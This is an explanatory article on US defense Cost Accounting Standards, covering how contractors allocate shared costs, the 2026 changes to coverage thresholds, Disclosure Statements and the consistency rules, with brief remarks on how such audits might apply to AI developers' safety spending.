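# US Defense Cost Accounting Standards and Contract Audits, and Whether They Could Verify AI Developers' Safety Spending

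## Why the government audits its suppliers' costs

Receipts alone can't show an outsider how much a company spent on a particular purpose if much of the money also served other purposes. Someone has to decide how much of each shared cost belongs to that purpose. The US government has faced this problem since at least the First World War, because it pays many defense contractors according to what the work costs them. It regulates how they divide their costs through the Cost Accounting Standards (CAS), which a small federal body, the CAS Board, writes and amends. The Defense Department's Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) examines contractors' books. The same problem arises when an AI developer states what it spends on safety, since the researchers and computers used for safety work are often used for other work too.

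### When the buyer repays the costs

A buyer does not always need to know the seller's costs. Suppose five firms compete to sell the Army boots under a fixed-price contract, in which the price stays the same whatever the boots cost to make. The Army can judge whether the price is reasonable by comparing the offers. If the winner wastes leather, it bears the loss, and how it splits its rent between the Army's boots and those it sells in shops does not affect what the Army pays.

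Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the contractor's allowable costs, usually with a fee. It uses these contracts mostly for work that is hard to price in advance, such as developing a new weapon. The amount it pays therefore depends on the contractor's own accounts. A contractor that also sells to other customers at fixed prices has a motive to charge shared costs to the government, which reimburses them, because the same costs charged to the other customers would reduce its profit.

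Many contracts lie between the two. When the government negotiates a fixed price with the only firm able to do the work, the price does not change with actual costs, but the negotiators start from the contractor's estimate of them. The CAS Board Review Panel, ten experts brought together by Congress's audit office, called both these and cost-reimbursement contracts "cost-based" in *Future Role of the Cost Accounting Standards Board* (1999). According to the Panel, government auditors examine cost-type contracts at pricing, during the work and at final payment. They examine fixed-price contracts at pricing, and afterwards only to check whether the contractor gave defective data. The Panel also recommended exempting firm fixed-price contracts from the standards when the government had not asked for certified cost data, because the standards did not protect the government in those cases.

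### Dividing a factory's costs

A hypothetical factory makes pumps for the Navy, which reimburses its costs, and for a shipping line, which pays a fixed price. A cost objective is anything to which accountants charge costs, such as a contract, a product or a department. The two pump contracts are the factory's final cost objectives, meaning that costs charged to them are not then charged to anything else.

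The steel in the Navy's pumps and the wages of the people who assemble them are direct costs, because the factory can identify each with one final cost objective. The building, electricity, maintenance crew and supervisors serve both customers, so their costs are indirect. The factory gathers these indirect costs into a cost pool, here $6 million for the year, and divides the pool by an allocation base, a measure of activity that both contracts share.

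Suppose the Navy's pumps account for 60 percent of the factory's direct labor dollars but only 30 percent of its machine hours, because the Navy wants careful handwork and the shipping line's pumps are made by automatic machines.

| Costs for the year ($ million) | Navy | Shipping line | Whole factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labor | 3.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Materials | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Share of the pool, by labor dollars | 3.6 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
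| **Total, by labor dollars** | **8.6** | **8.4** | **17.0** |
| Share of the pool, by machine hours | 1.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| **Total, by machine hours** | **6.8** | **10.2** | **17.0** |

The choice of base adds $1.8 million to the Navy's bill or removes it, even if every invoice is genuine. The fairer base is the one closer to the cause of the cost, which is machine hours if the pool is mostly power and repairs for the machines, or labor dollars if it is mostly supervision of the workforce.

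Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general purchasing rules, a cost is allocable, or properly chargeable to a contract, if the charge follows the benefits received or some other equitable relationship. The CAS Board Review Panel described three ways a cost can pass this broad test. The contractor incurred it specifically for the contract; it benefits both the contract and other work, and the contractor can split it in reasonable proportion; or the business as a whole cannot run without it, even though nobody can trace it to a particular contract. The Navy's steel passes in the first way, the electricity in the second and the factory manager's salary in the third. An office that sells only to shipping lines should fail. If the factory still puts that office's annual cost of $500,000 into the pool and divides the pool by labor dollars, the Navy pays $300,000 of that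 cost.

A cost must also be allowable, meaning that the government has agreed to pay for that kind of cost at all. Interest is the standard example of an unallowable cost. The factory may have borrowed to build the hall where it makes both kinds of pump, so part of the interest clearly relates to the Navy's work, but the purchasing rules exclude interest and the Navy repays none of it. An auditor must therefore check each item against both tests, and an honest contractor can get either one wrong.

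### What financial accounts leave out

Many companies already prepare financial statements under Generally Accepted Accounting Principles (GAAP), the US rules for such statements, and pay outside accountants to audit them. The Navy cannot rely on these alone. The pump factory's total is $17 million whichever base it uses, so an accountant could confirm that total without learning whether the Navy owes $8.6 million or $6.8 million. A Senate committee gave this reason for wanting separate rules in 1970. It said that financial accounting covers everything a company does in a period, while cost accounting works out how much of the expense belongs to one product or service.

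The CAS Board's *Conformance of CAS to GAAP* (2019) explains the difference in more detail. Cost accounting measures the size of a cost, assigns it to a year, and allocates it to a cost objective. When the factory buys a machine, it measures the purchase price, assigns that price to the years of the machine's working life, and allocates each year's share to the pumps. Over the decades GAAP has acquired many rules on measurement and assignment, because investors want to compare one year or one company with another. The Board's staff found little in GAAP on allocation. GAAP statements may report costs for a product line or a division, but not for a single contract.

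The staff sorted the 19 standards accordingly. They thought GAAP was most likely to be able to replace the seven that dealt mainly with measurement and assignment. They proposed leaving unchanged the four that dealt mainly with allocation, along with eight others on matters such as pensions and the basic principles of consistency. The 1999 Panel's comparison is consistent with this. It matched 13 of the standards with related parts of GAAP, and the six without a match include those on allocating headquarters costs, general administrative costs and indirect cost pools.

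Congress had prompted the exercise in the defense authorization act for 2017 by requiring the Board to conform its standards to GAAP while protecting the government's interests. In July 2026 the Board rescinded its standards on paid leave and the purchase of materials, and nearly all of those on buying and depreciating equipment, because it considered GAAP a reasonable substitute. Mondaq's *CAS Board Publishes Final Rule Rescinding CAS 404, 408, 409, And 4117* (2026) lists four requirements on equipment that the Board kept. In September the Board rescinded a fifth standard, on the use of predetermined costs for labor and materials. All five come from the staff's group of seven, and none is an allocation standard.

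The Defense Department plans to move from cost accounting to GAAP to make it easier for companies to do business with the military, Cohn (2026) reported in September in *Pentagon to start using U.S. GAAP instead of cost accounting*. Yet in August the department had told its buyers to seek actual cost information in negotiations worth $10 million or more, whether or not the law requires certified data, according to Mondaq's *CAS Board Raises Contract Thresholds To $35 Million And Eliminates CAS 407*. These policies are hard to reconcile, because the cost of one product for one customer depends on how costs are allocated, and where no rule governs the allocation, the contractor will choose its own method.

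### The CAS Board

Federal rules on contractors' costs are older than the Board. A 1916 law taxing munitions makers' profits listed which costs counted in calculating profit, and contracting officers, the officials who sign and administer contracts, used that list to decide which costs to repay. Treasury rules issued from 1934 onward replaced it, followed by a joint War and Navy Department handbook in 1942 and a military purchasing regulation in 1949. These texts included some principles for dividing overhead, but contractors kept broad latitude even after a more detailed revision in 1959.

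Admiral Hyman G. Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, thought contractors had far too much latitude in accounting for their costs. In 1968 he testified to Congress that it was nearly impossible to find out the profit on a particular contract, because nobody controlled the definitions and contractors shifted their treatment of costs. He asked for uniform accounting standards. Other witnesses told the House Banking and Currency Committee that existing regulations and GAAP already gave enough guidance, and that new standards would interfere with commercial accounting. The committee sided with Rickover in some haste. According to a speech by an official of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit office and now the Government Accountability Office, nobody had invited agencies, industry or the accounting profession to comment before the House passed the bill on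 June 4, 1968. The law as enacted only ordered the GAO to study whether uniform standards were feasible.

GAO's *Feasibility of Applying Uniform Cost-Accounting Standards To Negotiated Defense Contracts* (January 1970) reported that the Defense Department awarded about $33 billion of its roughly $38 billion in annual military contracts by negotiation instead of sealed bids. The auditors found that some contractors had estimated a contract's costs by one accepted accounting method and recorded them by another. Some had charged the same cost twice, once directly and again through overhead, or had hidden unallowable charges in overhead rates. Others had put costs of their commercial business into general cost pools and billed the government for part of them. GAO also found overruns on contractors' own research that reappeared under another name. Some contractors had charged the government the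 full cost of equipment as a current expense, and some had not passed on refunds from suppliers.

GAO concluded that standards were feasible and that their benefits should outweigh their cost. The second conclusion rested on judgment, since the study did not quantify the benefits and, as the 1999 Panel pointed out, did not discuss the costs. The examples show that misallocation occurred in several forms, but not how common it was.

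Congress created the CAS Board in August 1970 as an independent body in the legislative branch, chaired by the head of GAO, who chose the other four members. By the end of the decade the Board had issued its 19 standards. Congress then considered the job essentially done and did not fund the Board for fiscal year 1981, so it stopped work in 1980. Its standards stayed in force.

What followed is a fair argument for keeping such a board. Disputes broke out over the meaning of nine of the 19 standards. The Defense Department took over maintaining the standards and tried to loosen the one on depreciation, so that contractors could recover the price of new equipment faster and so invest more. GAO objected that this was using an accounting rule to make industrial policy and warned that it could cost as much as $2.4 billion. The department eventually, essentially, gave up. In 1988 Congress re-established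 the Board within the Office of Management and Budget and gave it exclusive authority over the standards. Congress also extended the standards from defense contracts to all federal contracts, though since October 1, 2026 only negotiated contracts above $35 million are covered, as National Law Review's *CAS Threshold Jumps from $2.5 Million to $35 Million* (2026) explains.

### Uniformity and consistency

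Since 1970, the Board has had two main aims, uniformity and consistency. Uniformity means that similar companies account for similar costs in similar ways. Consistency means that each company accounts for its costs the same way over time, and uses the same method to estimate a cost as to bill it.

Uniformity matters most when the government compares suppliers. A second pump factory, identical to the first except that it allocates its overhead by machine hours, would estimate the cost of the Navy's pumps at $6.8 million, while the first estimates $8.6 million. The Navy could mistakenly conclude that the second factory is more efficient, even though both spend the same amount.

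Consistency protects the government from a contractor that switches accounting methods. The first factory could estimate its costs by machine hours, win the work at $6.8 million, and then record its costs by labor dollars and claim $8.6 million. This is the first abuse on GAO's list. Switching methods between years, or between commercial and military contracts, also lets a contractor move costs to wherever they will be reimbursed.

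Uniformity is much harder to achieve than consistency. GAO had already concluded in 1970 that no one could prescribe an exact method for every kind of cost in every kind of business. The Board therefore wrote many of its standards as principles or as criteria for choosing among methods, and its goal became more uniformity rather than complete uniformity. Consistency is less demanding because a contractor may choose its own method as long as it keeps using it. The Section 809 Panel's *Report of the Advisory Panel on Streamlining and Codifying Acquisition Regulations* (2018) recounts that when the Board created a lighter tier of rules in 1977 for contractors with less government work, it kept only two standards for them, both on consistency. In 2026, the Board proposed dropping the standard on predetermined costs. It argued, in a passage reproduced in Redstone GCI's *An Update on the Cost Accounting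 Standards (CAS) Board’s Shift Toward GAAP* (2026), that the government was adequately protected for most purposes if contractors disclosed their GAAP practices and followed them consistently.

That argument applies to a contractor that changes its method, but not to one that chose a bad method at the start. If the pump factory's overhead is nearly all power and repairs for the machines, and the factory has allocated it by labor dollars in every estimate and bill for ten years, its method has been consistent, yet the Navy has overpaid by as much as $1.8 million each year. A bad method can also leave the contractor underpaid. The CAS Board (2020) lists fairness to both parties among its longstanding concerns, and only a rule about which allocation base suits which cost pool can ensure it.

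## Which contracts the standards cover

The standards bind a company only through the contracts it signs, and since October 1, 2026, far fewer contracts have triggered them. *Increase of Monetary Thresholds and Other Matters Related to Cost Accounting Standards* (2026), a final rule the CAS Board published on September 1, sets the current test. A contracting officer checks the size of the contract, looks for an exemption, and then decides whether the contractor must follow every standard in force or only four.

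### One contract, step by step

The Navy's share of the pump factory's costs came to as much as $8.6 million a year. A one-year contract for that amount would be exempt, because the standards don't cover negotiated contracts or subcontracts of $35 million or less. A five-year contract for $43 million would exceed that threshold. An order that one segment of a company (a division that reports its own costs) places with another counts as a subcontract, so the same threshold applies to work that stays inside a company.

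The contracting officer then looks for an exemption. Besides contracts below the floor, the Board's list contains:

- sealed-bid contracts, which the government awards without negotiating;
- contracts and subcontracts with small businesses;
- purchases of commercial products and services, broadly the kind of thing that private customers also buy;
- contracts whose price a law or regulation sets;
- firm-fixed-price contracts that a supplier won in adequate price competition without submitting certified cost or pricing data, meaning figures that it formally declares to be accurate, complete and current;
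- contracts with foreign governments (foreign companies must follow only the two standards on consistency, CAS 401 and 402);
- foreign companies' subcontracts, performed abroad, on one NATO ship program.

In most of these cases, the market, competition or a law has already set the price. An AI developer that sells the Defense Department the same subscription it sells to banks would normally be exempt from the standards, even with a contract worth $500 million.

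In section 1806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress slightly widened the list of exemptions. The exemptions for commercial purchases, competed fixed-price work and legally set prices can now apply to part of a contract as well as to a whole contract. If one contract buys ready-made software and also pays for custom development at cost, the software part can be exempt while the development is still covered by the standards.

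The pump factory's contract is covered if the factory is too large to count as a small business and the Navy is reimbursing it for pumps that nobody else buys. Full coverage applies when a business unit receives a single covered award of $100 million or more, or received covered awards adding up to that much in its previous accounting period. Otherwise, the unit has modified coverage, which consists of four standards: the two on consistency, one on unallowable costs (CAS 405) and one on accounting periods (CAS 406).

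At $43 million the factory has modified coverage, so it must estimate and bill the Navy's costs by the same method, but CAS 418, the standard on dividing indirect costs, does not apply. The standards therefore do not govern the factory's choice between labor dollars and machine hours, which is worth $1.8 million a year to the Navy.

| | Before October 1, 2026 | Since October 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
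| Floor for any coverage | $2.5 million, once the contractor had won a contract above $7.5 million | $35 million |
| Full coverage, and the duty to file a Disclosure Statement | $50 million | $100 million |
| Largest contract for which an agency head can waive the standards without the Board's approval | $15 million | $100 million |

Doubling the full-coverage threshold did little more than offset inflation since 2000. The CAS Board's proposed rule of the same title (March 2026) traces the threshold from $10 million in 1977 to $25 million in 1993 and $50 million in 2000, and calculates that inflation alone would have raised the last figure to $92 million. The floor, by contrast, rose fourteenfold. Congress had previously tied it to the threshold in the law on certified cost or pricing data, so the two rose together, but section 1806 ended that link.

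There is some doubt about when the new thresholds began to apply. The Board's rule took effect on October 1, but Morgan Lewis' *GovCon Update* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, dates both thresholds from June 30. Contractors that signed covered contracts in the summer of 2026 have reason to check which threshold their contract uses. Section 1806 also changes the Board's makeup, according to HKA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the act.

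Full coverage tends to spread within a business unit, which caused a problem when the threshold changed. One commenter on the proposed rule gave the example of a contractor with a $50 million contract, fully covered under the old threshold, that then wins a $40 million contract under the new one. The two total less than $100 million, yet the existing full coverage would have extended to the new award, while a newcomer bidding for the same work would have faced only the four standards of modified coverage. The Board agreed that this was unfair and now lets such a unit move to modified coverage at the start of its next full accounting period if it would not meet the $100 million test and has no unresolved violations of the standards.

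### Contracts that work by orders

Many federal contracts don't fix a quantity in advance. Under an indefinite delivery contract, the government guarantees a minimum, sets a ceiling, and places orders as it needs the work. Orders under these and similar arrangements totaled $467 billion in fiscal year 2024, or 60 percent of all contract obligations, so it matters a great deal whether the $35 million test applies to the ceiling or to each order.

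Under the Board's rule, the contracting officer tests each order separately if the government has given the contract to several suppliers, who then compete for orders. If one supplier holds the contract, the officer tests the contract's ceiling once, at the start. For example, four orders of $30 million each, none of them exempt for another reason, would all fall outside the standards under a multiple-award contract. Under a single-award contract with a ceiling of $120 million, all four would be covered, and the contractor would have full coverage.

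The Board's main reason is that a sole supplier faces no competition for the next order, and the longer the arrangement lasts, the harder it is for the government to leave. A second, practical reason is that with several suppliers, nobody knows at the outset who will win which order, whether there will be competition for it, or whether the government will need certified cost data. The ceiling is therefore a poor guide to what any one supplier will receive.

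Industry wanted the order-by-order test for both types, as the Section 809 Panel had recommended, and argued that a contract's ceiling is a poor guide to the value of the orders actually placed. The Board checked this against 369 single-award contracts from fiscal year 2020 that contained the clause applying the standards. Nearly 65 percent had received orders worth at least 90 percent of the original ceiling. Of the contracts valued at $35 million or more, 75 percent had received orders above $35 million.

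The figures support the Board's claim that contracts with higher ceilings tend to receive more in orders. They also mean that about a quarter of the larger contracts would have come under the standards without ever reaching the floor in actual orders. The Board compared these cases to ordinary contracts whose optional extra years the government never takes up, and accepted the risk. But it exempted a single-award contract as a whole if the contract allows only commercial purchases, or if it allows only firm-fixed-price orders and the supplier won it in competition without certified data.

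### Fewer contractors, nearly the same money

The Board expects the $35 million floor to remove about 60 percent of the business segments that the standards covered, while keeping over 90 percent of the dollars. It counted 773 entities subject to full coverage between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, with contracts worth $1.22 trillion. A $100 million threshold for full coverage would have reduced that to 564 entities, with contracts worth $1.21 trillion.

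The 209 entities that drop out, more than a quarter of the total, held less than 1 percent of the money, averaging under $60 million each over five years. The 564 that remain averaged more than $2 billion each. The money is probably even more concentrated than these figures show, because the Board counted each government registration number as a separate segment, and a large defense company can hold many of them.

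With money distributed this way, a regulator can exempt many firms and still oversee most of the spending, which is a good argument for some kind of threshold. But the Board measured contract value and not how often contractors misallocated costs, so its figures do not show that the exempted contracts were harmless. "Less than 10 percent" of the dollars can also be a large sum. A tenth of $1.22 trillion is $122 billion over five years, and the total under all forms of coverage was more than $1.22 trillion. The estimates also leave out most subcontracting, because the government has little data on it. All nine sets of public comments supported the increases, and none supplied figures to test them.

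The contract-value threshold also limits coverage to companies that sell a lot to the government on terms that depend on cost. A very large company with few such contracts falls below the threshold, however much it spends in total.

### The standards that remain

Companies with full coverage have fewer rules to follow than they did at the start of 2026. Of the 19 standards, 14 survive whole.

| Subject | Standards |
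|---|---|
| Consistency, unallowable costs and accounting periods (the four in modified coverage) | CAS 401, 402, 405, 406 |
| Dividing headquarters, administrative and other indirect costs | CAS 403, 410, 418 |
| The contractor's own research, and the cost of preparing bids | CAS 420 |
| Pensions, deferred pay and insurance | CAS 412, 413, 415, 416 |
| The cost of capital tied up in facilities and construction | CAS 414, 417 |
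| Mostly rescinded: buying and depreciating equipment | CAS 404, 409 |
| Rescinded: predetermined costs, paid leave, materials | CAS 407, 408, 411 |

The July rule alone removed 68 of the 72 requirements in CAS 404, 408, 409 and 411 and more than 10,000 words of regulation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Seeks Industry Feedback on Contract Accounting Reforms* (2026). ExecutiveGov reported when the rule came out that the Board kept a few protections that GAAP does not offer, including one that stops merged contractors from charging the government twice for the same depreciation. These protections move into CAS 405, according to *CAS Board Formally Rescinds Four Standards*, a note by the accounting firm BDO. BDO adds that a contractor must keep following its established or disclosed practices even where the standard behind them has been rescinded.

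The rescissions left the allocation standards alone, but the higher threshold takes those standards away altogether from every contractor that drops to modified coverage.

### Nontraditional contractors

Full coverage now also decides whether several other cost rules apply. Under Section 1826 of the 2026 act, the law on certified cost or pricing data does not apply when the Defense Department buys from "nontraditional defense contractors." The section, quoted by the law firm Haynes Boone (2026), also exempts these purchases from Part 31 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which contains the tests of allocable and allowable cost. It exempts them from two clauses in the department's own purchasing rules as well, one on contractors' accounting systems and one on tracking a project's progress against its budget.

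The law defines a "nontraditional defense contractor" as any company that is not performing a fully covered contract and has not performed one in the past year. This includes many companies besides technology firms new to military work. A pump factory that has supplied the Navy for decades can qualify if it meets this test.

When the Board raised the threshold for full coverage to $100 million, it therefore enlarged the group that section 1826 exempts. The Board's estimates don't show this because they cover only the contractors and dollars that leave full coverage. For the pump factory, modified coverage leaves out CAS 418, and section 1826, read literally, leaves out the general rule that a charge must follow the benefit received. The Navy would have to rely on whatever terms it wrote into the contract. Contracting officers may well write such terms when they repay costs, but the regulation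 would no longer supply them automatically.

### The September 2026 memorandum

The Defense Department wants to go much further. On September 14, 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memorandum, "Fostering One Strong Industrial Base," that makes GAAP the preferred basis for contractors' accounts and makes exemption from the standards the norm. The department's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* had called for this change in November 2025. The memorandum also builds on an April 30 executive order that made fixed-price contracts the default across the government. That order reduces coverage indirectly, because competed fixed-price contracts are exempt.

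The department cannot rewrite the standards by memorandum because Congress gave that power to the CAS Board alone. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, distinguishes the instructions that took effect on signature from those that need further action.

| Instruction | Status |
|---|---|
| Senior approval before a solicitation that could put a business unit under full coverage for the first time | In force since September 14 |
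| A written finding of specific, material risk before any discretionary review of a contractor's business systems | In force since September 14 |
| Exemption by default, with coverage attached to single contracts | Needs a CAS Board rule and possibly a law |
| An outside accounting firm's certificate in place of the department's own review of business systems | Needs new criteria and a formal deviation from the purchasing rules |
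| Profit margins that reflect risk, performance and private investment | Needs rulemaking |

The approval requirement has the most immediate effect on coverage. Before issuing the solicitation, officials must explain to the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment why competition, a commercial purchase, a fixed price set by competition, an exemption or a waiver would not work. The Under Secretary has 15 business days to decide or pass the request up to the Deputy Secretary. The legal test is unchanged, so the standards still apply to any contract that meets it, but the requirement gives officials a reason to design purchases that avoid full coverage. A company that stays out of full coverage also keeps its exemptions under section 1826.

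According to National Law Review's *DoW Signals Major Shift Away from CAS* (2026), the department was to propose narrower coverage to the Board within 60 days. The standards would cover only cost-based development and incentive-fee work that the government buys from a sole source, and they would apply to the individual contract instead of the whole business unit. Holland & Knight adds that they would still apply to the indirect cost pools relevant to such a contract. Some such link is unavoidable, since a company like the pump factory has one pool for all its customers.

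Under this plan, the standards would no longer cover sole-source production contracts at a firm fixed price, even though their prices are based on cost estimates. MeriTalk's *DOD Moves to Shift Contractor Accounting to Commercial Standards* (2026) reports that contracting officials could still use cost information where no market exists, but only information the company keeps in the ordinary course of business.

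The accountants' certificates also may not cover the split of costs between the Navy and the shipping line. A contractor's business systems include those it uses to record and estimate costs. In a July letter to industry, the department suggested modeling its requirements on section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which an outside auditor reports on a public company's controls over its financial reporting. Such a report, like an audit of GAAP statements, need not examine how costs are allocated. The department has yet to settle the criteria that will determine whether the certificates do.

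In Federal News Network's *DoD moves to replace government-unique accounting standards with GAAP* (2026), David Berteau, a former assistant secretary of defense, called the memorandum a huge step but expected "a long journey" before it reached contracts. The steps since October support his expectation. The heads of the department's pricing office and of DCAA have signed a statement that contractors may keep what they save under fixed-price contracts. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards* notes that the statement leaves price adjustments under the standards in place. On November 9, Legal 500's *Rethinking CAS* (2026) reported that many of the memorandum's provisions still needed regulatory or statutory action. GAO's *Cost Accounting Standards*, published on December 3, found that two defense agencies were still identifying which guidance to rewrite and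 which staff to train for the changes in the standards.

The 60-day period for submitting proposals to the Board ended on November 13. Even a prompt proposal would only have started the process, because the Board must publish a draft and consider comments before it changes a rule. Its rule raising the thresholds took more than six months to go from draft to effect, even though no commenter opposed the increases and an act of Congress already backed them.

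## Disclosure statements and the rules on consistency

Until the CAS Board narrows its rules, a business unit with full coverage must tell the government in writing how it accounts for its costs. Auditors check the unit's later estimates and bills against the fixed method described in this document, the Disclosure Statement. A unit with modified coverage files no statement, so auditors compare its bills with its established practice. Both kinds of unit must follow CAS 401, 402, 405 and 406.

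### What a contractor must describe

Companies file disclosure statements on the February 1996 edition of form CASB DS-1 (Cost Accounting Standards Board, 1996). The form has eight parts. A segment that performs government contracts completes Parts I to VII, and a home office completes Parts I and VIII. Most answers are a mark or a letter code, with extra sheets for anything the codes don't cover.

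In Part I the contractor gives general information, such as what share of its sales comes from covered contracts and how it tracks unallowable costs. It also lists any costs it charges to the government from memorandum records, which are calculations outside its formal accounts, and explains how they reconcile with those accounts.

Part II deals with direct costs. The contractor marks, for example, whether it charges labor at each worker's actual pay, an average rate or a predetermined rate. The Board does not define direct labor or direct material here, so each contractor answers according to its own definitions. One company may treat agency workers as labor, another as material and a third as "other direct costs." In Part III the contractor codes each of 44 kinds of cost, including freight, travel, computer operations and security guards, as direct, indirect or sometimes one and sometimes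 the other. If it chooses the last code, it must explain when it treats the cost as direct and when as indirect.

Part IV covers indirect costs. The contractor lists its cost pools, what each contains and the base it uses to allocate each one. The form has codes for 16 bases, including sales, direct labor dollars, machine hours, headcount and square feet, and another code for any other base.

Part V covers depreciation. For each of 12 classes of asset, the contractor states how it spreads the cost over the years, how it estimates the asset's useful life and whether it deducts the resale value. It also states whether it uses the same methods in its financial accounts and tax returns. Part VI covers smaller matters such as vacation pay, severance and incidental income. If the pump factory rents out a spare room, it must say whether it subtracts the rent from the cost pool that includes the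 building's costs.

In Part VII the contractor describes its pensions, deferred pay and insurance. For each pension plan that guarantees a benefit, it names the actuarial method and explains how it arrives at the assumptions, but under the instructions it leaves out their current values. A contractor with more than three plans needs to describe only the largest ones, as long as they make up at least 80 percent of the cost. In Part VIII the headquarters explains which costs it charges to particular segments, which it divides through separate pools, and how it spreads the rest over all segments.

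The completed form therefore contains methods and hardly any amounts. It does not show what the pump factory spends on electricity, but an auditor should be able to use it to repeat the factory's calculation once the factory supplies the figures. This is a good practical test of whether an answer is specific enough, and a letter code alone will usually fail it.

Suppose the factory wins a $120 million Navy contract and has to file. Its entry for overhead might look like this:

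| Item 4.1.0, overhead pools | The factory's answer |
|---|---|
| Name of pool | Manufacturing overhead |
| Allocation base code | H (direct labor dollars) |
| Major functions, activities and elements of cost | Pay and benefits of production supervisors, planners and maintenance crew; travel; electricity; machine repairs; depreciation of the factory building and machines; small tools and supplies |
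| Make-up of the allocation base | Wages, including overtime, of machinists and assemblers on all government and commercial contracts; excludes fringe benefits and agency workers |

The last two words can greatly change the Navy's bill. If half of the shipping line's $2 million of direct labor comes from an agency, leaving those workers out cuts the base from $5 million to $4 million. The Navy's share of the $6 million pool then rises from 60 to 75 percent, and its bill rises by $900,000. An auditor who saw only the letter H would not know that the agency workers had been left out.

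### Review, amendment and secrecy

Each segment files its own disclosure statement, and since October 2026 it does so only if it reaches the $100 million threshold by itself. The Cost Accounting Standards Board dropped the earlier first step of adding up the whole company's awards because commenters found it confusing. If a company has four segments that each win $40 million of covered work a year, none of them now has to file, although their awards total $160 million. The company's home office doesn't have to file either, because a home office reports only if at least one of its segments must.

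The contractor sends the statement to the contracting officer and a copy to the auditor. Someone with authority to sign for the contractor certifies that it is complete and accurate to the best of their knowledge, and a false statement can lead to prosecution.

The auditor then checks whether the statement is adequate, meaning that its description of the contractor's practices is current, accurate and complete, and advises the contracting officer. The officer should generally tell the contractor the result within 30 days of receiving the statement and ask for a new version if it is inadequate. In a separate, detailed review, the auditor examines whether the practices comply with the standards and the purchasing rules.

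A statement can pass one test and fail the other. The pump factory's entry is adequate because it clearly leaves out agency workers. It may well fail on compliance, since the factory now has to follow CAS 418 on indirect costs and agency workers use the same machines and supervisors as everyone else. If the factory had written only that it divides overhead "on an equitable basis," its practice might have been lawful, but the statement would have been too vague to be useful.

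Passing the adequacy test gives a contractor little protection. The contracting officer's notice means only that the practices in the statement are clear and that the officer currently knows of no undisclosed practices that belong there. Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, gives firms bidding for subcontracts the standard warning that, without a specific regulation or agreement, disclosure does not make a practice a "proper, approved, or agreed-to practice" for pricing work or reporting its cost. The government can therefore accept a statement and challenge a method in it several years later.

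The contractor must keep the statement up to date as its cost accounting practices change. The Board defines a cost accounting practice as any disclosed or established method of measuring a cost, assigning it to a period or allocating it to cost objectives. Any alteration in such a method counts as a change, with a few exceptions. If the price of electricity doubles, the factory's overhead rate goes up but its practice stays the same. The factory does change its practice if it starts dividing its overhead pool by machine hours, even if the Navy's bill stays the same.

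The exceptions cover new costs, costs that have been eliminated, and new treatments of costs that used to be too small to matter. When the factory opens its first test laboratory, the method it adopts for the laboratory's costs is not a change, because there was no earlier method. Closing the paint shop is not a change either. Whether the government may ask for a price adjustment depends on these distinctions.

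A contractor must amend its disclosure statement whenever its practices change, whether a new standard required the change or the contractor chose it, and whether or not the government knew about it. It certifies the amended version again and marks each altered line in the margin. The Cost Accounting Standards Board expects a contractor that moves from full to modified coverage under the 2026 thresholds to keep its existing practices. The Board will treat any change made during the move as unilateral, which exposes the contractor to a price adjustment.

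A contractor can keep its disclosure statement from the public by notifying the contracting officer that it contains trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The Board's regulations then bar the government from releasing the statement outside the government. The Freedom of Information Act exempts such information, and a federal employee who leaks it without legal authority commits a crime. The Board received comments from 105 sources on its first rules, and many raised the public availability of the statements, according to its explanatory note of February 1972, which appears in *FAR*, a collection of such notes from the accounting firm CohnReznick.

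Secrecy is justified because a rival that knew a factory's cost pools and allocation bases could estimate its prices much better. But it also means that only the government can compare two contractors' methods, and that investors, journalists and competing bidders cannot check whether a company follows the method it disclosed.

### Estimating and recording by the same method

CAS 401 and CAS 402 were the Board's first two standards. CAS 401 requires a contractor to use the same practices to estimate a contract's costs as it uses to record and report them. If the practices differ, nobody can tell whether an overrun came from bad work, a bad estimate or a change of method.

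In 1972, some contractors feared that they would have to rebuild their formal accounts to match their government bids. The Board's note in the CohnReznick collection shows that it did not require this, as long as contractors could reconcile their cost records with their financial records. The Board also let contractors use any quantitative tool for estimating. The pump factory may predict its assembly hours with a statistical model and later record them from time sheets, because it treats assembly hours as direct labor in both cases.

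Records must also be at least as detailed as estimates, and may be more detailed only if the costs are all of one kind. The factory may estimate one average wage for all its machinists and record what each of them earned, but it may not estimate each machinist's wage and record only the average. FindLaw's *9904.401–60 Illustrations* reproduces two of the Board's examples. One contractor estimates engineering labor by function, such as drafting and production engineering, but records it all in a single account. Another estimates one figure for machining that covers labor, material and overhead, but records the three separately. Both break the standard because their estimates cannot be compared item by item with their recorded costs.

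Arguments over scrap led the Board to issue an interpretation in 1976. Many contractors estimate the material they will waste as a percentage of the material they need. Suppose the factory adds 8 percent, or $160,000, to a $2 million estimate for steel, and then records all its steel in one account. The Navy cannot tell from that account whether the waste was 8 percent or 3 percent. To comply, the factory needs either past data that support the percentage or a program for recording actual scrap and comparing it with the estimate.

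### The double charge

Under CAS 402, a contractor must treat all costs incurred for the same purpose, in like circumstances, as either direct costs only or indirect costs only. This prevents a kind of double charge that is easy to miss because no invoice appears twice.

Suppose that $1 million of the pump factory's $6 million overhead pool is engineers' travel, half for the Navy's pumps and half for the shipping line's. The factory allocates the pool by labor dollars, so the Navy pays 60 percent of it. The factory then takes the travel for the Navy's pumps out of the pool and charges it directly to the Navy, but leaves the travel for the shipping line's pumps in the pool.

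| Treatment of $1 million of travel | Navy pays | Shipping line bears |
|---|---|---|
| All indirect | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| All direct | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Navy's travel direct, shipping line's indirect | $800,000 | $200,000 |

In the last row, the Navy pays for all of its own travel and also for 60 percent of the shipping line's. Either of the first two methods complies with CAS 402, but the third does not, even though every trip took place and every receipt is genuine.

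The Board gives a very similar example, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *9904.402-60 Illustrations*. A contractor that has always charged travel as an indirect cost wants to charge its direct workers' travel directly to a new contract. It may do so, but it must then amend its Disclosure Statement and stop including the same kind of travel for other contracts in the indirect cost pools that it allocates to covered government work.

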